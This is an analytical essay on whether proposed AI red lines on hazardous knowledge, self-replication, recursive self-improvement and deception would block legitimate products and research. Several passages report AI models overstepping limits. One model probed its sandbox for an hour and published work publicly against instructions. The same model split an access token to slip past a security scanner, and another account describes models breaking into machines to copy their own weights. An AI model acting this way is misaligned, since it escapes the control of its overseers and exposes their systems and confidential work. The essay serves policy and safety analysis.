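Unlearning changes a finished model so that it does badly on hazardous material but still does well on everything else. It is popular because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, and the first measurements usually look good. A variant in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reduced a model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. This variant changes the model's internal signals as it runs, not its weights, so it is most useful when the developer controls how the model runs.

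Unlearning tends not to last. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a standard unlearning method on the WMDP biology questions. The model got 26% right after unlearning, but 63% after a short period of retraining on the removed subject. With a hardened version of the method, it got only 36% right after retraining. That is much better, but a government would want much stronger protection before anyone published the weights of a dangerous model.

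Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse health questions and answer everyday ones. The model whose training data had medical words removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more everyday requests. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions. Developers can combine filtering with refusal training, but a crude filter may make the refusals less accurate. Rathi and Radford regard refusals alone as easy to bypass, and further training can remove them.

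A model can refuse more selectively, depending on who operates it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that gives hazardous answers only when the operator's own software inserts a special marker, and that refuses users who try to supply the marker themselves. An approved laboratory can still use the knowledge, but the paper acknowledges that someone else might defeat the mechanism.

Input and output filters are separate programs that check a user's requests and the model's answers, and can block either. They don't remove any knowledge from the model, but they do block some innocent requests. Retraining the model doesn't weaken them, though they work only on requests and answers that pass through them. O'Brien and colleagues think such filters can significantly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to prevent them all. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same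 research, argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible safeguards only where people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

At least one company already accepts some of these drawbacks. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about training, so outsiders can't easily find out how much useful biology they gave up.

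### Banning competence or controlling access

This suggests that separation works better for weapons knowledge than for self-copying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a filter can find. A coding agent's skills are not concentrated in this way. A filter that removed everything useful for setting up a server would also remove much of what the agent needs to know about computers.

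Critics of capability prohibitions can reasonably conclude that a ban on self-copying ability is a ban on competent agents, and they can make a similar argument about weapons. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that a model with PhD-level ability in other sciences should be expected to reach that level in virology too. It reports that OpenAI's o1, now an old model, scored about 87% on the WMDP benchmark, compared with 60% for human experts. If hazardous ability rises with general ability, a legal limit on hazardous ability also limits general ability, and every leading developer will reach that limit.

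The filtering experiments weaken that argument as it applies to weapons, because they show that a developer can limit a model's hazardous knowledge while keeping its general ability high. They don't refute it, because a much stronger model might work out the missing facts from what it still knows, and the models in these experiments were far too small to test that possibility.

Defenders of red lines can accept that useful and dangerous abilities come together and still argue for controlling how they are used. A pharmaceutical company's virologists could have a model that discusses viral genetics in detail, while the public version refuses to discuss it or lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. This would preserve most legitimate research if the vetting of users worked.

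Some evidence suggests that good conduct can vary independently of ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions and finds almost no correlation, about 0.10, between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top for quality but was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet also ranked highly and behaved much better. Correlations like this can be fragile. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, seen across seven systems, disappeared with 18. Still, the difference in conduct between these two strong models is enough to show that ability doesn't determine behaviour.

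The same benchmark's results are discouraging for the loss-of-control lines, however, because models were consistently more inclined to take unsafe actions in cybersecurity and self-proliferation than in the other areas it covers. Ren and colleagues had also found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting attempts to trick them past their safeguards. Developers therefore can't expect better models to behave more safely automatically, and would have to work on safety separately.

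Access rules also stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can take the copies back or monitor what people do with them. Removing the biology knowledge before release is the more durable option for open-weight models, but it deprives researchers who rely on free models of knowledge they would have liked to use. A company that hosts its own model can keep that knowledge in the model and control who uses it.

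## Software agents that copy and deploy themselves

A red line that forbids only the act of unapproved copying hinders a product only if the product has to make copies that nobody approved. Cloud services and AI agents start copies all day, and people rarely review each one, but somebody has usually decided in advance how many copies are allowed, who pays for them and how to switch them off.

A badly worded rule would affect programmers first. Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool use through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

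### Ordinary software that makes copies

Autoscaling software starts and stops copies of a website as traffic changes, such as when a shopping site gets busier in the evening, to keep the load on its machines near a target. A common rule multiplies the number of running copies by the current load and divides by the target, so four copies at 90% of capacity, with a target of 60%, become six. An engineer also sets a maximum, so the software can't start a thousand machines because of a faulty measurement. Companies that host chatbots can scale their AI models in the same way, so rising demand creates new copies of a model, but the model takes no part in creating them. A rule against AI systems copying themselves would apply only if it treated the model and the scaling software as one system.

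Sub-agents are closer to the line because an AI system starts them. The main agent sends a model provider some instructions and a list of permitted tools, and the provider opens a new session, often with the same model. The sub-agent does its part of the job, such as checking one section of a large program, and returns the result. Agents now delegate dozens of tasks this way, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Starting a sub-agent is more like opening a second chat window than copying a file, because the model's weights stay where they were.

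The IDAIS rule might still forbid sub-agents, because it also covers creating new AI systems of similar ability. Drafters could state that a new session on a provider's existing model isn't a copy. That would be simple, but a thousand unsupervised sessions could do much of the harm that a thousand copies could. It would be safer to count sub-agents as copies and let the user's permission for the main agent cover a limited number of them.

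Deployment means putting a finished program on the machines where people will use it. An agent can write and run a script that builds the program, tests it, installs it on a server and restores the old version if something breaks. The State of AI, a website, reports that in April 2026 an engineer asked Claude to fix a stubborn class of software errors and that Claude, running on its own, shipped more than 800 fixes. The engineer authorised the job as a whole. An agent self-deploys when the program it deploys is itself, for instance when a company asks it to install a second copy in another office.

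An agent on a long job may also have to move to another machine, perhaps because its current one is running out of memory. It saves its files and a record of its progress, starts a session on the new machine, loads the saved material and shuts down the old session. Only the files and the record move if a provider hosts the model, but if the user runs the model locally, the weights have to move too, and two copies exist for a short time. If the shutdown fails, both sessions will keep running, and the owner may not notice until they are billed for the extra usage.

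| Activity | Who authorises the copies | Who pays | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaling | The engineer who sets the maximum | The company that runs the service | The company or its cloud provider |
| Sub-agents | The user who lets the main agent delegate | The user or the user's employer | The user or the model provider |
| Self-deployment | Whoever gives the agent access to the server | The server's owner | The server's owner |
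| Moving to another machine | Whoever controls both machines | The same person or company | The same person or company, if they know where the agent went |

None of these activities needs autonomous replication, because a responsible person can authorise the copies, pay for them and shut them down. The difficulty is that this person usually gives permission in advance and in general terms.

### What counts as explicit approval

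The strictest form of authorisation would require a person to approve each copy, which would be expensive for a company with many agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each agent needed ten approvals a day and each approval took one minute (both figures are invented for illustration), reviewing them would take 5,000 hours a day. Anthropic would need 625 reviewers working eight-hour days. Each would decide 480 cases a day and would probably stop reading them carefully well before the end of the day.

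Ten approvals a day may be too high a figure if agents need approval only to copy themselves, but it would be far too low if they needed approval for every action. Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent averaged over 1,000 a day.

A standing limit takes much less staff time. A manager might allow a group of 100 agents to run at most 200 copies between them, spend at most $2,000 and stop after 24 hours. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need 300 such limits. Spending ten minutes a day on each would take 50 hours a day, or the work of six or seven people.

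The company gives up reviewing each copy, so an agent could use its allowance for something the manager would have refused, and nobody would find out until later. The limit also has to apply to the whole group. If every agent may start ten others, three rounds produce 1,110 new agents without any of them exceeding its own limit. An agent might forget or evade a limit that exists only in its instructions, so the cloud account should enforce the limit by refusing further spending and cancelling the agents' access when the time runs out.

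A general instruction, such as "finish this job however you can", is the weakest form of authorisation. It takes no extra work to give, but almost every agent acts on one, so the red line would forbid very little if this counted as explicit approval. Drafters could exclude it by requiring a responsible person to set limits in advance on the number of copies, the spending and the duration. The published texts don't settle whether such standing limits are explicit enough. They should, because the answer heavily affects how hard it is to comply.

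Anthropic already relies on software for most of its checking. A monitor checks all its agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week after the actions have taken place, and a person sees about 50 of them. Under a strict reading of "human approval", the automated monitor would not count, although it probably catches mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss. These figures are Anthropic's own, but the company commits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would let them check such claims.

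### An agent that would not stop at the sandbox

Companies might still want agents that act without approval if such agents got more done. OpenAI had a chance to see whether they do with a model it built to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began to use the model.

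In one test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the environment meant to isolate it from the outside world, and then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries cite it.

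The improvement was valuable, but the model found it while doing what it had been asked to do. It then published the improvement without approval, which gave the idea to OpenAI's competitors. Customers would have no reason to pay for that, and many would be horrified if an agent published their confidential work.

An objection to this conclusion is that the same persistence may have produced both the discovery and the escape. Earlier models gave up on the upload, and OpenAI says that persistence is what makes the new model useful. Training an agent never to exceed its permission might therefore make it give up too early on hard problems. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember its instructions over long jobs, and added a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user. It then restored limited access. OpenAI has seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several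 weeks since, although their first version interrupted legitimate work too often and needed tuning. So OpenAI could still offer the product under tighter control, though with some interruptions. The trial was short and OpenAI judged the results itself, but the company had a strong commercial reason not to restrict the model if its unapproved actions were valuable.

Another incident suggests that approving each step may not be enough to control copying. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. An agent might similarly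 get separate permissions to read its own files, rent a machine and start a program, and end up with a copy of itself that no person knowingly authorised.

OpenAI later replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour but still missed some. In one missed case, the model started a second coding-agent session with looser permissions than the task required. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to enter. OpenAI rated both cases as low in severity, and neither involved a copy of the model's weights. But they show that limiting the number of sub-agents isn't enough. Limits should also prevent a sub-agent from having more freedom than the agent that started it, and restrict both to named machines.

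### An agent with its own money

An agent that supports itself financially is a better candidate for a product that needs unapproved copying. For example, an agent might run an online archive, charging small fees, paying for its own servers and starting a new copy of itself whenever a server fails. If its founder wants the archive to last for a century, she could argue that nobody will be left to approve the next copy after she dies.

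The financial side of agents copying and deploying themselves is becoming easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classifies more than 1,000 public connectors that give AI agents access to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents carry out transactions and not just read data. The researchers relied on public listings and didn't check that the connectors worked as advertised.

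But the archive doesn't need unapproved copying. Its founder could authorise three copies at a time, let the agent replace any that fail, and cap the agent's spending at its earnings. She could leave a charity the power to renew or cancel this permission. If the charity forgot to renew it, the archive would close. That would be a real loss, but simpler software without an AI agent could keep the files online.

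A service that has to survive attempts to shut it down is a harder case. The police can arrest the person who can shut down a dissidents' publishing tool, so a tool that nobody can shut down is more valuable to its users. File-sharing networks, where volunteers keep copies of documents on their own computers, are already a partial substitute. An agent that found and paid for new machines as the old ones disappeared might well do better, so the ban would take something away from people with a legitimate purpose.

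Even so, if a hostile government can't stop an agent, its makers can't stop it either if it malfunctions or starts using its money for something else. The termination principle in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would forbid such an agent even if a person had approved every copy. Anyone who defends this product has to reject the red line's purpose, not just its wording.

### Tests of self-replication

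The UK AI Security Institute tracks AI models' ability to self-replicate with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. The tests cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In some tasks, the model has to buy computing time from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. The institute reports that by summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

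That doesn't mean those models had a 60% chance of copying themselves. The tests are simplified and cover each stage separately, whereas a real attempt would have to succeed at every stage without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models were also better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told.

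In a 2026 experiment that combined several of the steps, Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, told models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 to break into another computer on a test network and copy themselves onto it. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that some succeeded. They exploited flaws in web applications, took the credentials that controlled the server, and transferred model weights along with the software needed to run them as an agent. In some runs, the original agent delegated the task to a sub-agent.

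Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI system. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who took no part in the study, was less alarmed. He pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws, and that a company with even moderate monitoring would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network each time an agent broke into a machine. His point about size holds for large models but is less reassuring for small ones. The experiment shows that models can carry out the whole sequence against weak defences, which RepliBench's separate tasks could not show, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a well-run network.

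Whether such research crosses the red line depends on the wording. Palisade's researchers asked for the copies and controlled the network, so they would comply with a rule against unapproved copying. The IDAIS rule also requires human assistance, but the test is meant to find out whether a model can copy itself without help. A success would show that the model was already in breach before anyone tested it. Developers would then have a reason not to test, unless the law also required it.

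Research on whether models copy themselves spontaneously is the hardest to accommodate, because telling the model to do it would ruin the experiment. The UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts when it reported in December 2025. Futurism mentions an older version of ChatGPT that tried to copy itself to another drive in a simulation after learning that it faced shutdown, although that scenario partly prompts the behaviour. A researcher can still give explicit approval without telling the model. She could record in advance that the model may copy itself onto two named machines in an isolated network, or put a dummy file where the weights would normally be. If a real copy left that network, it would be unapproved and her laboratory would be in breach.

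## AI systems that do AI research

The leading AI companies openly want AI systems that can do AI research, whereas few customers want an agent that copies itself without permission. The companies' staff already use AI to write code and run experiments, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Red lines on self-improvement forbid the most automated version of this work, so it is harder to argue that they block nothing useful than it is for any other red line.

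How much legitimate research a ban on recursive self-improvement would stop depends on how the term is defined. According to Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*, some companies apply it to any feedback from AI that helps improve a model, and others only to AI that does the whole job autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same article that the first kind has gone on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban that included this practice would stop most current AI development, while a ban on only the autonomous kind would stop nothing yet, if OpenAI is right that it "is not happening today".

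### From tuning settings to building a successor

The simplest part of AI research to automate is tuning, which means adjusting numerical settings such as how quickly a model learns. Before the Go-playing program AlphaGo met the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its developers used an automatic search to tune its settings. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Yutian Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that this raised the program's win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%. People chose which settings to search and what counted as success.

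Writing the code takes more skill. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure covers all kinds of code, much of which may be unrelated to training.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a clearer case of AI speeding up its developer's model training. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Engineers still chose the problem and decided how the test would score solutions.

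An AI system can also run experiments, deciding what to try next based on the last result. The OpenAI model that published its work on GitHub without permission found a quicker way to train a small language model this way. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has experimented with having AI models train and improve other models. Thickstun says such efforts have produced "minor improvements, but not big creative leaps". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, thinks today's companies are much closer to such leaps.

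OpenAI says its staff still choose its research directions, deciding which problems deserve time and computing power. In the last stage, an AI system would make those choices, do all the other work and produce a more capable successor. No company has reported an AI system doing all of this without people.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure automation

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system easily complies with a rule that requires human help.

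Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", a term it applies to work that people supervise. Its September post on the pace of AI development puts that share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Both measurements are self-reported. OpenAI relied on its own data, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much those models had contributed. The companies may want to look advanced to investors and cautious to regulators, so it isn't obvious whether they would be tempted to overstate or understate the figures. If a law depended on such a figure, someone outside the company would have to produce it.

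Neither company's progress had led to a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development by September 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. A doubling would have required about 28 points a year. Ramez Naam also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026).

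The lack of a doubling in research pace is roughly what partial automation should produce. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The lack of a doubling is therefore weak evidence that automation has stalled. It also gives little reassurance about what would happen if Claude's share reached 90%, because by the same calculation research would then go ten times as fast.

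### What the red lines would allow

The IDAIS rule on self-improvement requires "explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose a company's board approves a budget, and an AI system then spends three months designing, training and testing a more capable model with no help from the staff. The run has approval but no assistance, so it crosses the line. The company would be in breach even before the run began, because the rule applies to what a system is able to do. Calling the new model a separate product would not change this, since the rule also covers new systems of similar or greater ability. An AI system that trained a weaker model by itself would probably comply.

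IDAIS doesn't say how much help counts as assistance. If paying the electricity bill is enough, every run has assistance and the word adds nothing. If people must contribute ideas or check results, a company may have to keep them in jobs that the AI system could do alone. There is a safety argument for this requirement, though it could look like a rule to protect researchers' employment. OpenAI warns, in the post that Mint reports, that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Someone who has helped with the research is more likely to understand what she is approving. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, but a signature from someone who can't follow the work probably wouldn't meet them.

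The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* requires only authorisation, so it would allow the three-month run as long as the system couldn't start one without permission. It also applies only to systems that can "significantly" improve themselves. The IDAIS rule lacks that qualification and, read literally, would forbid a coding agent that keeps notes on its mistakes and does better the next day, because the agent has arguably improved itself without approval.

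A third approach is to allow the process only if people could stop it. In July 2026, participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts issued the Rome Declaration. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the declaration recommends preventing fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor" it and, if necessary, halt it. In the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on international development, similarly proposes not allowing recursive self-improvement until people can reliably limit the computing resources and autonomy it requires. These conditions are closer to the purpose of the red line than a signature is, but somebody has to show that the monitoring works on a system that may be cleverer than the people monitoring it.

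OpenAI's own threshold concerns ability and speed. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, treats self-improvement as "Critical" in either of two cases. One is an AI agent that does research better than the best human scientists, which is meant to give warning before the pace of progress changes. The other is a fivefold increase in that pace, the threshold Segerie cited in his argument with habryka. The framework's example is a generation of progress that takes about four weeks. A company could reach the fivefold pace with people still approving every step, so OpenAI's threshold can apply to research that both campaign texts permit.

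| Text | What it requires | An approved run in which AI builds its successor without help |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Human approval and assistance | Forbidden, along with any system able to do it |
| Global Call | Human authorisation | Allowed |
| Rome Declaration | Means to monitor and halt the process | Allowed if people can do both |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Adequate safeguards once a system reaches the Critical threshold | If the system reaches it, development stops until OpenAI has specified the safeguards |

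The reply that the red lines are narrow doesn't work for the IDAIS rule. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which followed the Beijing meeting, added that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy won't cross such lines. A company that sets out to build a fully automated researcher can hardly prove that the finished system will be unable to do research without help. Supporters of the rule might answer that such a project isn't legitimate, but it is lawful, and they would need a reason other than the red line itself to call it illegitimate.

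IDAIS has since turned to other dangers. Its 2026 London Declaration focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentions loss of control as a broader future challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### Calls to limit self-improvement until it is safe

On 24 September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society, which manage the Global Call, joined AI Safety Connect in asking for limits on recursive self-improvement until it is safe. The request is stricter than the example in their campaign's FAQ, which would let a responsible person authorise the work today. It is less absolute than a ban "under any circumstances", because the limits would end once recursive self-improvement was safe.

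Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had made a similar request in an open letter ten days earlier. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) summarises the letter as asking countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. Mark Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, supports the request. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Türk also rejected the industry's argument about innovation, on the ground that nobody should have to give up human rights for progress. That position is stronger than the narrowness reply in one respect, because it would still hold if a limit turned out to prevent something useful.

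OpenAI has said almost the same thing about the most extreme case, that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". But OpenAI and Türk disagree about who should decide. OpenAI says the decision must depend on people's ability to keep control and on informed democratic choices, but for now the company sets its own safeguards. Türk wants governments to regulate, arguing that no company should decide by itself which risks the world must accept.

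The critics also distrust the companies that have asked for caution. Anthropic wanted AI laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). In November, a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), accused the company of rushing towards recursive self-improvement.

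### What AI researchers think of a red line

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked AI researchers about red lines on automated research. They invited 182 and interviewed 25, in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics.

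Twenty of the 25 participants considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines would help. Even supporters saw difficulties, including that a threshold precise enough to enforce may no longer track the danger. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway improvement. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but might overstate or understate a model's ability to improve itself.

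Timing was another difficulty. A former researcher at a leading company said that red lines set too early "could handicap beneficial development", while those set too late are useless. A current researcher thought that AI might pass any threshold chosen now without much consequence, in which case a ban would have blocked progress for nothing. This directly challenges the reply that the red lines are narrow. However, the ban would restrict this researcher's employer, and if the prediction is wrong, the consequences would be worse than those of an unnecessary ban.

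Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One called verification "a nightmare", and some thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". He seems to have meant that a crude rule is at least transparent, whereas outsiders can't check more sophisticated oversight.

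Almost all the participants favoured transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and more information about the models that companies use internally. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view on deployment expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves. If they are right, banning the release of such models would do little to limit self-improvement, because companies could use them internally for years.

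These interviews are better evidence of what the objections are than of how many researchers hold them. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, Field and colleagues did not choose them at random, and one author did most of the transcript coding. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments", so a participant could support a red line and oppose a ban, or the reverse.

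The paper omits the stricter wording of the IDAIS rule, which it quotes as forbidding an AI system to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The original forbids a system to be *able* to do so, and it requires assistance as well as approval. Without those words, the rule prohibits only the act, and a company can satisfy it by giving permission. Leading laboratories could comply with that version much more easily.

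### Which benefits need people to be absent

TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) says that recursive self-improvement appeals to researchers because it promises rapid breakthroughs in fields from medicine to engineering. But a hospital or an engineering firm needs the resulting model and has no reason to care whether people helped build it. A red line would make these users wait longer for better models. If a better model arrives two years later because people had to take part in building it, patients may die who would otherwise have lived. The harm from delay can therefore be serious even though no medical product has to cross the line.

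How much human involvement slows research depends on what else slows it. Suppose a hypothetical round of research takes ten days, nine for work that AI could take over and one for human review. If AI does its part ten times as fast, a round takes 1.9 days with the review and 0.9 without it, so the laboratory would work about five times as fast as before with its reviewers and eleven times as fast without them. With the review, the laboratory could not exceed ten times its old pace, however fast the AI became. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

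The answer changes if the laboratory spends much of its time waiting for computers. Participants raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. Suppose that five of the ten days go on running experiments that nobody can speed up, four on work that AI can do almost instantly, and one on review. A round then takes six days with the reviewers and five without. Removing them makes the laboratory only a fifth faster, which is too little to justify giving up its main chance to notice that something has gone wrong. A company would still want that extra speed if its rivals had it, but an international rule that also bound the rivals would remove most of the reason to want it.

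Automated alignment research is a harder case, because it might provide the safety that Türk and the campaigners are waiting for. It uses AI for much of the research into making AI systems do what their developers intend. If AI speeds up other AI research while safety research stays at a human pace, methods for controlling AI will fall further behind. A ban on AI systems doing any AI research could therefore delay the safety advances that would allow the ban to be lifted.

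Much of this work can proceed without crossing the lines on self-improvement. An AI system might use small models to test a hundred ways of detecting dishonest answers, without producing a model as capable as itself. Some methods would eventually need to be tested on a model as capable as the AI system doing the research, and under the IDAIS rule people would have to approve that test and help with it.

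Human researchers would have good reason to help review safety research done by AI systems. An AI system with bad intentions, or one that tends to please the people it works for, could report that a faulty safety method works. The research is meant to give people grounds for trusting AI systems, and it can't do that if they have to trust the system that did it. Human review takes time, but without it the results are worth much less.

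Because the IDAIS red line is worded in terms of capability, it could forbid a system that its owner used only for safety research. A system that can do alignment research by itself can design experiments, write training code and judge the results, so it has most of the skills needed to build a more capable successor. An exemption for safety research would be hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful to customers.

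Requiring permission for each successor would be more practical. IDAIS already wants governments to register training runs above a set level of computing power or capability, and a company could be required to get a named person's approval at the same threshold. A company trains few models of that size, so approving them would take far less time than reviewing every agent, and standing limits could cover smaller experiments. Brakel wants countries to invest in technology for verifying the use of AI hardware, which might help inspectors find unregistered runs. Inspectors would be less likely to notice improvements that need no large run, such as better tools for an existing model. To give meaningful approval, the named person would also need to know how the AI system arrived at the successor's design, which might take weeks of studying the research.

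## Products and experiments that involve deception

A person who has to approve an AI system's copies or its successor needs accurate information about the system. If the system misleads her, she may approve something dangerous. A red line on deception would guard against this, but plenty of lawful software misleads people, from poker programs to fake servers that waste an intruder's time. A ban on all deception would forbid these products, so a red line that allows them would have to specify whom AI systems may not deceive, and about what.

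### What the deception line covers

The IDAIS rule prohibits systems that can "consistently" mislead their "designers or regulators" about how likely or able they are to cross one of the other four red lines, such as the one on cyberattacks. Lying to a customer, a rival player or the public doesn't break the rule.

The rule is broad in one respect, because it covers anything that causes a misunderstanding, whether or not the misunderstanding serves a goal of the system. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "behavioral deception" for misleading output that arises from training without any such goal. A model that wrongly told its designers it knew nothing about hacking would cross the line if they believed it every time, even if the answer were an honest mistake. That is sensible, since the designers end up with the same false belief either way.

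The same taxonomy separates deception of developers, evaluators and users. IDAIS leaves out independent evaluators, although a regulator may rely on their reports. Its use of the word "consistently" leaves another gap, because a laboratory may run the decisive test only once. Drafters could close both gaps by adding evaluators and covering even a single deception in a formal safety test.

Summaries of the rule tend to omit its limits. A bracketed note in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a later IDAIS statement, describes the Beijing text as prohibiting systems that can "deceive their creators". Taken literally, this wording would forbid a poker program that could bluff its own programmer.

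### Lawful products that mislead someone

Meta's Cicero is the best-known AI system accused of lying in a game. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its developers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, citing deals that Cicero broke and a commitment it never intended to keep. In one game Cicero, playing Austria, broke an agreement by attacking Russia, then told the Russian player it had expected to be betrayed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero could win most games but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion, so its lies may have contributed little to its victories.

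Deception matters more in Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid being identified by the other players. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment that adjusted the internal signals of the models playing the impostors to make them more honest. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one method and to 20% with another. An AI product that plays the impostor therefore needs to deceive to be a good opponent. But it deceives the other players about its role in the game, which the IDAIS rule allows.

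| Activity | Who is misled | About what | Does the overseer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing in a game | The other players | The agent's role or next move | Yes, the developer built it to play a bluffing game |
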